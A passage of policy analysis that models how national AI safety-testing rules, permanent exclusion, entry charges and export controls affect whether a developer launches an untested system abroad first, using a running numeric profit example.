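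Qi warns that a developer might respond to one country's safety standard by releasing its system earlier somewhere else. Suppose the developer in the running example has no rival and earns 40% of its profit at home, where the government forbids untested systems. If the rule covers only sales at home, the developer can launch abroad today and at home a year later. It expects $193 billion if it does this and $188.1 billion if it waits everywhere. If the catastrophe would cross borders, people at home would face the same danger as without the rule and would also lose a year of benefits.

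The government could instead permanently exclude any system that its developer had launched anywhere without passing the test. Launching abroad today would then be worth only $117.8 billion, and the developer would wait everywhere, even if a rival raised the cost of waiting to 30% of its profit. The rule works if the home market provides at least 4.5% of the developer's profit when there is no rival, or about 30% when there is one. A small country could therefore make a developer wait if there were no rival, but would probably need to act with other countries if there were one.

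Permanent exclusion might not be credible. If the system had worked safely abroad for a year, voters would want it, and the government would be tempted to allow it. A large entry charge for such systems would be easier to enforce. In this example, the charge would have to be about $5 billion without a rival and $35 billion with one.

A government can also regulate developers based in its territory wherever they launch their models. Developers could try to move abroad, but moving researchers and data centers takes time. The government could use export controls to stop them from sending a model's weights to a foreign subsidiary that would launch it.

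None of these rules reaches a foreign rival that has no staff, assets or customers in the country. If that rival is likely to launch a system with the same flaw, a long compulsory wait at home may achieve very little. The government can still require short tests, which give the rival less time to take customers than a long wait would, and warn the rival about any flaw the tests reveal. A rival that would suffer from the catastrophe has its own reason to repair the flaw, and the warning could protect people in both countries. But the warning might also reveal how the system works, so officials would have to decide how much detail the rival needs.
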